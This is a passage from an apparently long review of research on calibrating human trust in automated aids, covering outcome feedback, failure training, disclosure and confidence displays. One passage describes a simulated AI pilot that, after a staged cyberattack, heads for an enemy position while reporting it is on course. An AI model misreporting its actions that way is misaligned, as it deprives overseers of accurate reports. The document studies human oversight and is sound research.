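The study cannot show which feature of the email task lowered trust. Sending an email is irreversible and visible to someone else. Students also rated the agent's success lowest on this task, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more on the others, so they may have trusted it less partly because it performed worse.

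Wanting a confirmation step also does not mean a person will read it. The students spent about 45 minutes with the agent and asked for a prompt before one memorable action. Anthropic's testers got prompts throughout their sessions, and 86% of the testers approved the dangerous one.

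## Does telling operators who was right calibrate their trust?

If a ground team inspects every vehicle the drone has filmed and radios back what each one was, the operator learns whether the aid was right in each case. This outcome feedback should bring trust into line with the aid's reliability. In the Beta equation described earlier, an operator who starts with a = 4 and b = 1 trusts the aid at 80%. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, and successes and failures count equally, trust falls to 67% after 10 cases and to 61% after 100.

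This expectation assumes that operators see the results and take them in, that the aid stays the same for long enough, and that a change in trust changes what operators do. Experiments have found problems with most of these assumptions, even when participants learned the right answer every time.

### Visible errors and excuses for them

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which Cameron University students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids.

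Students who had heard why the aid might err did not distrust it. Knowing the reason raised both their trust and their reliance even when neither was warranted, so the explanation did not make their trust more accurate.

An explanation can make errors easier to forgive without helping the operator predict them. A drone operator who hears that the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for vehicles still does not know how often this happens. It is more useful to tell the operator that the aid learned from daylight pictures, because the operator then knows which labels to doubt.

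### An aid that improves or deteriorates

In the colour experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell even among people whose aid was improving, perhaps because nobody told them whether it was right. Holland and Neyedli added feedback in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. They gave 80 people the same task, with 300 trials in six blocks. The aid again improved from 50% to 100% reliability for one group and declined from 100% to 50% for the other. After every trial, participants learned the true answer and whether they had been right. Their pay depended on their accuracy, and they regularly rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability.

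Trust stayed level in both groups, although Holland and Neyedli had expected it to follow the aid's reliability. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout (p < 0.001). By the last block, people whose aid was now always right still trusted it less than people whose aid was now no better than chance. Self-confidence did not change either.

The difference between the groups may be less certain than the p-value suggests. The reported test has 452 degrees of freedom, but a comparison of two groups totalling 80 people would normally have 78. The analysis seems to have treated each person's six blocks almost as if they came from six different people.

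Some of the second group's higher trust is what we would expect from someone who kept careful track of how often the aid was right. The table gives the aid's reliability in each block and its share of right answers since the start.

| Block | Improving aid: this block | Improving aid: total so far | Declining aid: this block | Declining aid: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
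| 2 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

Participants' trust followed neither the aid's current reliability nor its overall record. A lasting first impression fits their ratings better. If they had trusted the aid according to its overall record, the group with the declining aid would have trusted it more until the very end, but the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 50 points to nothing. In the experiment, the gap showed no sign of shrinking.

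Participants' scores rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but this could happen even if they never adapted to it. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and follows the aid in half of all trials regardless of the image, will score 60% when the aid performs at chance and 85% when it is perfect. Someone who follows it in 80% of trials will score 54% and 94%. Scores varied more steeply with reliability in the group that began with a perfect aid, so that group may have relied on the aid more throughout.

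Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because trust had fallen in both groups in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment. However, trust was also stable in the 2024 experiment by Holland and colleagues, which gave no feedback. None of the three experiments compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't, so they can't show what feedback contributed. They do show that giving participants the correct answer after each of 300 trials was not enough to make trust follow a large change.

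### Feedback that did change trust

Trust responds more clearly when a failure is hard to miss. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people used a driving simulator with automation that let them do other things but sometimes required them to take back control. After a failure, their trust dropped immediately and then fully recovered. They watched the system more closely when the failure began and less closely when it ended. These drivers experienced the failure directly, whereas the people in the colour task read a message about an image they could barely judge.

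A message telling people who was right can also calibrate their trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two online experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI model's predictions for the same couples and could revise their estimates. The model had been right about 79% of the time in tests.

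Some participants also saw which factors drove the model's predictions, either in general or for the particular couple. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple. Ahn and colleagues measured trust by weight of advice, which is how far people moved their own estimates towards the AI's.

Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by about 0.1, but this effect was not reliable. Feedback improved accuracy less than it raised trust. It reduced the average error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the difference could be due to chance.

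To find the reason, Ahn and colleagues examined how people used the advice. If a participant guesses 40% and the AI says 70%, a final answer of 90% overshoots the advice and one of 30% contradicts it. With feedback, overshooting rose from 8.5% to 21.3% of cases and contradiction from 3.2% to 6.6%. When following the AI had just made their answer worse, people also gave it less weight on the next couple, and their error on that couple tended to grow.

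Contradiction harmed accuracy, but overshooting did so only when people moved about twice the distance to the AI's estimate or further. The main measure, absolute error, also favours extreme answers. For a couple with a 70% chance of a second date, an answer of 100% has an expected error of 0.30, while the accurate answer of 70% has an expected error of 0.42.

The drop in trust after a bad result points to a more general problem with feedback on forecasts. If an AI correctly gives each of ten couples a 70% chance of wanting a second date, about three of them will not want one. A participant who sees one of these three learns almost nothing about the AI, yet the result looks like an error. Feedback works better for a question with a definite answer, such as whether a vehicle is a tank.

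The dating experiments also could not show whether feedback calibrates trust. Every group used the same AI, which was more accurate on average than the participants, so relying on it more was usually better. A feedback method that increased reliance on any AI, accurate or not, would have done just as well.

### Three places where feedback can fail

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju varied reliability by task. They gave 240 people the same simulated AI assistant, which was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in random order. In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was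 to be right next time.

Before each task, participants also said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief. They then calculated how far each result should move that belief under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

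That average could arise in different ways, which the same researchers separated in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the 7,200 trials. They point out that feedback can fail in three ways:

- The operator's belief does not change.
- It changes in the right direction, but too little.
- It changes, but the operator's reliance does not.

Participants left their estimate of the AI's accuracy unchanged in 67.3% of trials, and changed it by less than five points or not at all in 76.4%. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they expected. People who never changed an estimate in all 30 trials were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy at the end of a task. The others started 30.5 points away and finished 21.1 points away, so their error fell by less than a third after ten results.

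Some of the unchanged estimates were probably reasonable. Someone who trusts the AI at 70%, and is as confident in that estimate as if they had seen ten earlier cases, should raise it to 72.7% after a success. Few people would bother to move a slider by so little. But these changes add up, and a person who ignores each one will miss their combined effect.

The second failure is harder to establish. In trials where the estimate changed, the response was 95% of what Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with 49% across all trials. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from this that people who update do so almost perfectly. A person whose belief rises by 2 points per trial, but who reports it only in tens, will give the same report in four trials out of five and raise it by 10 in the fifth. Looking only at the trials where the report changed would make this person seem to overreact, even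 though their belief rises steadily.

On the third, beliefs affected behaviour modestly. In the original analysis, a 10-point rise in belief went with roughly 17% to 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. At that rate, a person who handed over half the questions when their trust in the AI was 50% would hand over about two thirds when it was 90%. People would get the most answers right by handing over every question once they expected the AI to do better than they would. But the figure pools 240 people, and the average would also rise gradually if each person switched sharply at a different level of trust.

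The failures need different remedies. An operator whose belief does not change may need the same evidence in a more noticeable form. An operator who knows the aid is poor, but accepts its labels because there are only ten seconds to decide, does not benefit from being told again that a label was wrong.

Feedback on one task can also wrongly change people's trust in an AI on another. When participants began a new task, each extra 10 points of belief in the AI from the previous task raised their starting belief by about 3 points. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality. That seems too strict, since a well-made system may well be good at several tasks. But the carry-over misled people here, because the AI's success with pictures did not predict its success with grammar.

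### Late, rare and missing outcomes

Participants in these experiments learned the answer within seconds, but a drone operator may wait days for someone to reach the vehicle, and often nobody does. By the time results arrive, the operator may have forgotten what made the label look convincing, and the software may have changed.

Ahn and colleagues report Lu and Yin's finding that when people had limited feedback on a model's performance, they judged it by how often it agreed with them. Agreement is a poor substitute for that feedback if the person and the machine make the same mistakes. If the same decoys fool both an operator and an aid, the two will agree on every decoy, and the operator will trust the aid more after each shared error.

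Operators learn little about a machine that rarely fails, even when they are promptly told the outcome of every case. An aid that is right 95% of the time makes five times as many errors as one that is right 99% of the time. But over 20 cases, the 95% aid has a 36% chance of making no errors, and the 99% aid has an 18% chance of making at least one.

Suppose an operator has one of these two aids and wants to find out which by counting its errors over a fixed number of cases. If errors are independent and the operator accepts a 5% risk of being wrong whichever aid it is, the operator needs at least 181 cases, and would conclude that the aid is the better one if it made four errors or fewer.

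| Aid's reliability | Average errors in 181 cases | Chance of four errors or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.1 | 4.9% |
| 99% | 1.8 | 96.4% |

At ten confirmed results a week, this takes 18 weeks. The operator needs only 14 results to tell an aid that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, allowing up to two errors. Outcome feedback can expose a bad aid quickly, but it is slow to distinguish a good one from an excellent one. The 14 results must also come from the relevant conditions. If one result in ten comes from a night flight, the operator will need about 140 results to get 14 from night flights.

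Missing results are more misleading when they are not missing at random. Suppose the aid labels 100 vehicles as tanks and 80 of them are. The operator accepts 80 labels, of which 75 are right, and rejects 20, of which 5 are right. If the ground team inspects only the vehicles whose labels the operator accepted, the aid will appear to be right 94% of the time (75 out of 80) instead of 80%, because the operator was good at rejecting wrong labels.

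This operator will also never learn that five of the rejected labels marked real tanks. Programmers have the same problem when they reject an agent's code, because code that nobody runs has no outcome. An organisation could supply this missing feedback by inspecting a random sample of what operators reject, but this takes time and is sometimes impossible.

### Single results or running totals

An operator who receives results one at a time has to keep a mental tally. Biswas and colleagues propose that the system show the tally instead, with a line such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session". A running total might change beliefs that single results do not. An operator who trusts the aid at 90% can dismiss each error as bad luck, but will find it harder to dismiss a display that reads 14 out of 20. Participants in their experiment saw only single results, and in the reanalysis Biswas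 and colleagues call for experiments that test cumulative summaries.

A total can also mislead. In the colour experiment, a display of the declining aid's record would have shown 80% just before the aid started guessing. Counting only recent cases would reveal the decline sooner, but a short count is unreliable. Over 20 cases, an aid that is right 80% of the time typically scores about 9 points above or below that figure. Combining different tasks is just as risky. A single total for the three tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues would have shown 60%, which was correct for planning trips but off by 30 points for the other two.

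A reliability figure based on few cases is less exact than it looks. If a system is right in eight of ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true reliability runs from 44% to 97%. Biswas and colleagues therefore suggest telling users how many cases the figure is based on.

Unlike a total, case-by-case results show operators which cases the aid got wrong. If four of the last five errors came after sunset, an operator who saw each result can learn to doubt the aid at night, while one told just that the aid was right 15 times out of 20 can only trust it a little less at all hours. Separate totals for day and night would also show the pattern, but the designer would have to know beforehand that light mattered.

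## Should trainees be warned of failures or made to experience them?

Operators get outcome feedback only after they have relied on the machine in real work, but training can prepare them earlier. A trainer can tell the drone operator that the aid mislabels vehicles at night, or stage a simulated night flight in which the operator accepts a few wrong labels and then learns they were wrong. The simulation takes far longer to build and fly than the minute needed for a warning, so it is worth doing only if it changes what operators do afterwards.

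### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

A series of experiments in Berlin compared the two methods. In one, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The students could check the aid at any time by clicking on a gauge or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks, which divided their attention.

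The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system. For half the students, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly, while for the other half it raised no alarm for two of the ten. To make sure these students noticed, the experimenter had them record every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they received outcome feedback along with the experience of failure.

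In the test that followed, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. Missing a problem because no alarm sounds is an omission error, and following wrong advice is a commission error.

| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
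| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were very small. The percentages in the first row represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the true effect could be considerably smaller, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference (p < 0.01).

The students' behaviour before the first missed alarm helps to explain the gap. While the aid reported no problem, students who had experienced missed alarms in training clicked on about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned that the aid might miss a problem.

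By the second missed alarm, the warned students had also experienced one, and they did almost as well as the others. An easier second fault could also explain this, but then the experienced students should have improved too, and they did not. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. However, most of the warned students overlooked that first fault until the system had reached a critical state.

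### Why the extra care stayed with one function

Experiencing missed alarms did not improve how students handled the aid's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, students in both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the students who caught it had been looking at 89% of the necessary readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

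In a similar earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that the result was the reverse. Those trainees verified later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but they did not look at more readings while the aid was silent.

To catch faults the aid misses, an operator has to keep watching the gauges when nothing seems wrong, and to catch wrong diagnoses, the operator has to compare them with particular readings after an alarm. A student who has seen the aid miss two faults and diagnose eight correctly has evidence that the first precaution is needed, but only the general warning as a reason to take the second.

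Bahner and colleagues therefore see the result as high functional specificity, the ability to trust one part of a system less without distrusting the rest. But Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust spread from one function of a component to another. They relied on trust ratings, while the Berlin experiment recorded only clicks and errors. The students may have learned a routine of clicking through the gauges without forming any opinion about which part of the aid was weaker.

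Either way, caution about one function helps only if the other functions are reliable. The students' own experience gave them no reason to doubt the diagnoses, and about three quarters followed the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. For the drone operator, that would mean practicing with wrong labels, vehicles that the aid fails to mark, and a camera that loses its target. Such training is feasible for a machine with a few functions, but it would be much harder to design for an AI agent that edits files, runs commands and sends messages, because the agent can fail in more ways than any trainer could stage.

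### Does the lesson last?

The Berlin group later tested whether one wrong diagnosis protects people against another. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 88 engineering students a more capable aid, which also carried out the repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. All the students heard that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

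| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is significant (p < 0.03), but it depends on very few people. With one more error among the students who had experienced an earlier failure, the same test would give a p-value of 0.06. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports the same experiment with the same students and figures, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

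Nearly all the benefit came from students who saw only five correct diagnoses between the failures. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The errors suggest that a recent failure makes people more careful, but they do not show that the effect lasts.

The students' checking is better evidence that the effect of an early failure lasts. Over four half-hour blocks, students who had experienced one looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, and the difference did not reliably shrink. Their reported trust, however, dropped sharply after the failure and then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. If so, trust ratings taken some time after a course may wrongly suggest that trainees have forgotten the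 failure.

In the experiment on coding agents, by contrast, people seemed to become careless again after one correct task. That result came from only six people, and the tasks also differed. The Berlin students had learned which readings to check for each fault, whereas the programmers had to work out what might be wrong with the code.

None of this shows how people behave months later. Manzey and colleagues note that their sessions compressed a process that takes months or years at work into a few hours.

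Trainers must also decide how many failures a course should contain. If the real system seldom fails, they have to stage failures more often than they really occur, or trainees would rarely meet one. In the Beta equation described earlier, with a = 4 and b = 1 at the start and equal weights, the eight alarms and two missed alarms of the first Berlin course leave trust at 12/15, or 80%. That was roughly right for the test, in which the aid detected 12 of 14 faults. But an operator whose real system misses only one fault in 100 would start work with far too little trust, and would need about 100 real faults to reach 97%. This might do little harm if it only makes the operator check more, but it could do more harm with a machine like the automatic pump, where a distrustful operator takes over and never sees the automation succeed.

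### Looking without seeing

Training people to check more does not guarantee that they take in what they see. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, six had skipped readings they needed, but the other five had opened all the readings they needed.

Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five students who had checked the readings but still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, four could not report them correctly. Three of these four reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the flow they had just looked at was much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

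In another experiment in the same paper, 18 people followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, though 11 of them had looked at all the readings needed to check it. Those who followed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, while those who noticed the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something without noticing it.

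A trainer who only counted clicks would have missed these people's problem. Asking trainees what a reading showed, as the researchers did, would reveal it. It is unclear whether experiencing a failure helps with this problem, because only two students who had experienced an earlier failure followed the second wrong diagnosis.

### Preparing a team for a faulty pilot

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested a course intended to calibrate trust. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who exchanged text messages with a pilot. The researchers told the participants that the pilot was an AI system, but it was a person in another room following a script.

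The teams received one of three kinds of training, each with a slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission:

- Control training covered the basic tasks.
- Calibration training added that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that teams would need to be persistent with it. During practice the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told participants to send the message again because of a possible malfunction.
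- Coordination training encouraged participants to share essential information. During practice the pilot set an example by sending or requesting it after 20 seconds instead of 60.

All teams then flew five missions. The first went smoothly. In the other four, the drone's equipment failed at some points and the pilot at others. The pilot might fail to understand a message, fly at the wrong speed and height, or, after a simulated cyberattack, head for an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

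Teams given calibration training were no better than control teams at overcoming the pilot's failures, and not reliably faster at photographing targets. Teams given coordination training photographed targets faster than control teams and were more likely to overcome the pilot's failures (p = 0.024), but they were no more likely to overcome failures of the drone's equipment.

One reason may be that trust made little practical difference. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so even teams that distrusted it had to rely on it to finish the mission. Teams could resolve most of the pilot's failures by sending it accurate information repeatedly until the information registered. Coordination training had taught teams to send information promptly, while calibration training had mainly warned them to expect failures.

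The Berlin results suggest another reason. Johnson and colleagues staged only one failure in calibration training, a slow reply. If the effect of a failure is limited to the function that failed, a slow reply is poor preparation for a pilot that misunderstands instructions or flies off under an attacker's control. They also gave the warning and the staged failure together, so their experiment can't show what each contributed.

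### Is steadier trust better calibrated?

Calibration training did affect one measure of trust. After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot". Teams with calibration training reported about the same trust both times, and after the last mission they trusted the pilot more than control teams (p = 0.002) and teams with coordination training (p = 0.049) did. An eight-item questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no reliable effect of training.

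Johnson and colleagues interpret the steady ratings as a sign of calibration, because participants expected failures and so the failures did not disappoint them. But steady trust can still be too high or too low if it started that way. The table shows three hypothetical people who work with a pilot that handles 70% of its messages correctly.

| | Trust at first | Trust after many messages | Calibrated at the end? |
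|---|---|---|---|
| Expects mistakes and sees about as many as expected | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Expects few mistakes and learns otherwise | 95% | 70% | Yes |
| Expects few mistakes and excuses those that occur | 95% | 95% | No |

The person whose trust falls ends up as well calibrated as the one whose trust was right from the start. Researchers would need to compare trust with the pilot's actual record to tell whether someone has realistic expectations or is making excuses, and a rating on a five-point scale does not allow that comparison.

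If calibration training had lowered expectations, the teams that received it should have trusted the pilot less than the others after the first mission, before anything had gone wrong. But the analysis found a significant difference between the groups only after the last mission. Telling teams that the pilot was still in development may have excused its failures, much as giving people reasons for errors raised unwarranted trust in the camouflaged-soldier studies by Dzindolet and colleagues.

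The teams with coordination training trusted the pilot less, but this does not seem to have hurt them, since they overcame more of the pilot's failures. Their lower trust may have been justified because the pilot was unreliable, and they knew how to deal with that.

### Telling drivers why the car might fail

A driving-simulator experiment from 2019 produced a similar pattern. Its 47 participants played a game while riding in a self-driving car on a motorway. About half learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency safe mode. The rest learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Partway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for 23 of the participants.

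The less informed group's trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale and then returned to about 5.6. The better informed group's trust hardly changed, going from 5.8 to 5.7 and back to 5.8. Only the first group's drop was significant, but with groups of 11 and 12 people, that does not establish that the groups differed.

The better informed drivers had also experienced a malfunction in a practice drive, so the study did not isolate the effect of information. It also did not show whether their trust was more accurate. Before the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as the others did, although they had just learned of a specific weakness. By the end, the two groups that had experienced the malfunction gave nearly the same trust ratings. The researchers measured only reported trust, so we can't tell whether drivers who knew about glare watched the road more closely near white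 lorries.

### Telling operators which errors to expect

Information can be more precise than a general warning. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people search for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers used two settings for the aid. It was right in 83% of images on both, but it tended to miss more mines on one and raise more false alarms on the other.

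These figures, calculated from the aid's errors, show that a well-informed operator would trust the boxes less and the absence of a box more when the setting produced more false alarms. The operator's overall trust in the aid would not change with the setting.

| Setting | Mines missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 50 images without a mine) | Right when it draws a box | Right when it draws none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
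| Few false alarms | 11 | 6 | 87% | 80% |
| Many false alarms | 5 | 12 | 79% | 88% |

Before each set of images, half of the participants heard which setting the aid was on and how many false alarms to expect. They trusted the aid more than the uninformed participants did (p = 0.04). They also reported mines about as readily on both settings, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But informed participants were no better at telling images with a mine from images without one.

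The rise in trust is hard to interpret. Everyone used the same aid, and a questionnaire score can't show whether the uninformed group trusted it too little or the informed group trusted it too much. The script also gave the false alarm rate as 24% or 12% of trials, but those were percentages of the images without a mine. The true figures were 12% and 6% of all trials. Anyone who took the script literally expected twice as many false alarms as there were, yet the informed group still reported more trust. Being open about errors may raise trust regardless of the error rate disclosed.

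The aid may not have deserved much reliance. After some practice, participants judged 84% of images correctly without it, and 81% and 82% with it. Nobody told them their results during the test, so they had little chance to discover that the aid wasn't improving their accuracy.

### Showing lay users a model's limitations

Ventura and colleagues tested disclosure by showing 418 members of the public in the UK an AI system that estimates whether a mark on the skin is a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Five groups received different introductions. One group saw no examples, and three saw predictions in which the system was confident, unconfident or both. The fifth also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction greatly even though the skin was the same. Each participant then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated the accuracy of each.

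The disclosure had little effect. People who learned about the limitation rated individual predictions somewhat differently from people who saw no examples, but the difference was inconsistent. A 30-item trust questionnaire showed no effect once the researchers allowed for other differences between participants, such as a general tendency to trust AI. The system's confidence in the examples, whether high or low, made no difference.

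The cases people saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. Each participant worked through one of five sets of cases, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions were.

Much of that 31% may come from how the researchers measured calibration, as the distance between a person's rating and the system's performance. Someone who answers 70% to everything will be 5 points out if the system was right in 75% of cases and 20 points out if it was right in 90%. The set can therefore explain a lot of the variation in calibration even if the person noticed no difference between sets. When the researchers analysed the ratings themselves, the set accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

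Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. They saw many predictions but did not find out which marks were cancerous, so they did not learn which predictions had failed. In the Berlin training, by contrast, the experimenter made sure students knew about each missed alarm.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information, which leads to errors of omission and commission. They found it in experts as well as novices.

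The Berlin experiments, which Manzey helped to run, contradict the claim if it means that training makes no difference, but support it if it means that training can't eliminate the bias. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training were much less likely to overlook the first one in the test, and students who had experienced one wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow the next. However, 2 of the 11 students who had experienced missed alarms still overlooked a fault, and 2 of 44 still followed a second wrong diagnosis.

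Other results fit the claim better. Missed alarms in training did not reduce commission errors, and calibration training did not help teams handle a faulty pilot. The students who looked at contradictory readings without registering them also fit the review's explanation, in which attention is central. Telling people to check the readings can get them to open the readings but can't ensure that they notice what is there.

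Every student in the Berlin experiments heard a warning, and many made errors anyway, so a warning is clearly not enough to prevent them. It may still have reduced errors, but the experiments had no unwarned group for comparison. The sonar and skin-cancer experiments did compare people who received more and less information. Disclosure changed some ratings and, with the sonar images, how readily people reported a mine, but it did not clearly make judgements more accurate in either case.

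## What can a system tell its operator while it works?

A warning before the first mission can prepare the drone operator for wrong labels at night, but it cannot show which labels are wrong on a given night. The aid can give live feedback with each decision by displaying its confidence beside a label, prompting an operator who seems to rely on it too much, requesting help, or explaining its answer.

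### Confidence displays

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a computer aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. According to a presentation from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, the display showed the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

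Pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. Their estimates of the aid's accuracy were also closer to its actual performance, which is direct evidence of calibration. Pilots cannot work out which advice to doubt from an overall reliability figure.

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied people who guided a robot along a course while its reliability changed. Some received feedback on the robot's confidence. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the slide presentation *Designing Robots for Humans* that the feedback made no difference to trust but helped people divide control better between themselves and the robot. Those who received it also switched control modes more often and had a higher workload.

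People could time their choices better while their average trust in the robot stayed the same, if they trusted it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But the comparison is weak, because the 16 people who received feedback were 22 years old on average and the 12 who did not were 37.

Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing, which would limit the extra work. Operators would then learn to take a lack of warnings to mean that the system is working, as the Royal Majesty's officers did. That assumption is safe only if the robot can detect its own failures.

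### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Suppose the drone films 100 vehicles in the open and 100 under trees. The aid correctly labels 95 of those in the open and 60 of those under trees. The operator can identify 80% of the vehicles by eye in either setting, and accepts a label only if the displayed confidence is above 80%.

| Display | Confidence in the open | Confidence under trees | Labels accepted | Correct decisions (of 200) |
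|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 60% | Those in the open | 175 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 85% | All | 155 |
| Underconfident | 75% | 40% | None | 160 |
| Right only on average | 77.5% | 77.5% | None | 160 |

The overconfident display is worse than none, since an operator who knows only the aid's average accuracy gets 160, as in the earlier day-and-night example. But the overconfident display still gives lower figures under trees, so an operator who learned that 85% means 60% could use it as well as the accurate one. An operator could not learn to make the flat display useful.

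Few people work out such a correction on their own. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence differed.

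| AI's average confidence | Adoption of its advice | Gain in participants' accuracy | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | (no mismatch) |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 more people. This time they told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, showed them the correct answer after each practice task, and summarised the AI's performance at the end of practice. About three quarters of participants now recognised the mismatch. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its right advice. Their final results did not improve.

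Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions fell too, from 4.99 to 4.42, although participants had just heard that the AI was more accurate than its confidence scores implied. They seem to have treated a fault in the scores as a fault in the predictions. Correcting the scores before anyone sees them therefore looks more promising than asking people to allow for the fault.

An accurate confidence score is of limited use to operators who misjudge their own accuracy, because they have to compare it with their own confidence. In an experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), showing the AI's confidence reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and performance did not improve. People found it extremely hard to reach the right decision when both their own confidence and the AI's were wrong.

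### Prompting only when trust seems wrong

A confidence display is always on, whether or not the operator needs it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a system that stays quiet until the operator's choices suggest a problem. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate how often the automation succeeds in present conditions, and how often the operator would succeed by hand.
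2. Observe which of the two the operator chooses. Choosing the automation implies that the operator trusts it more than their own skill, and choosing manual work implies the opposite.
3. Compare the choice with the estimates. Choosing the automation when the operator would do better by hand counts as overtrust. Choosing manual work when the automation would do better counts as undertrust.
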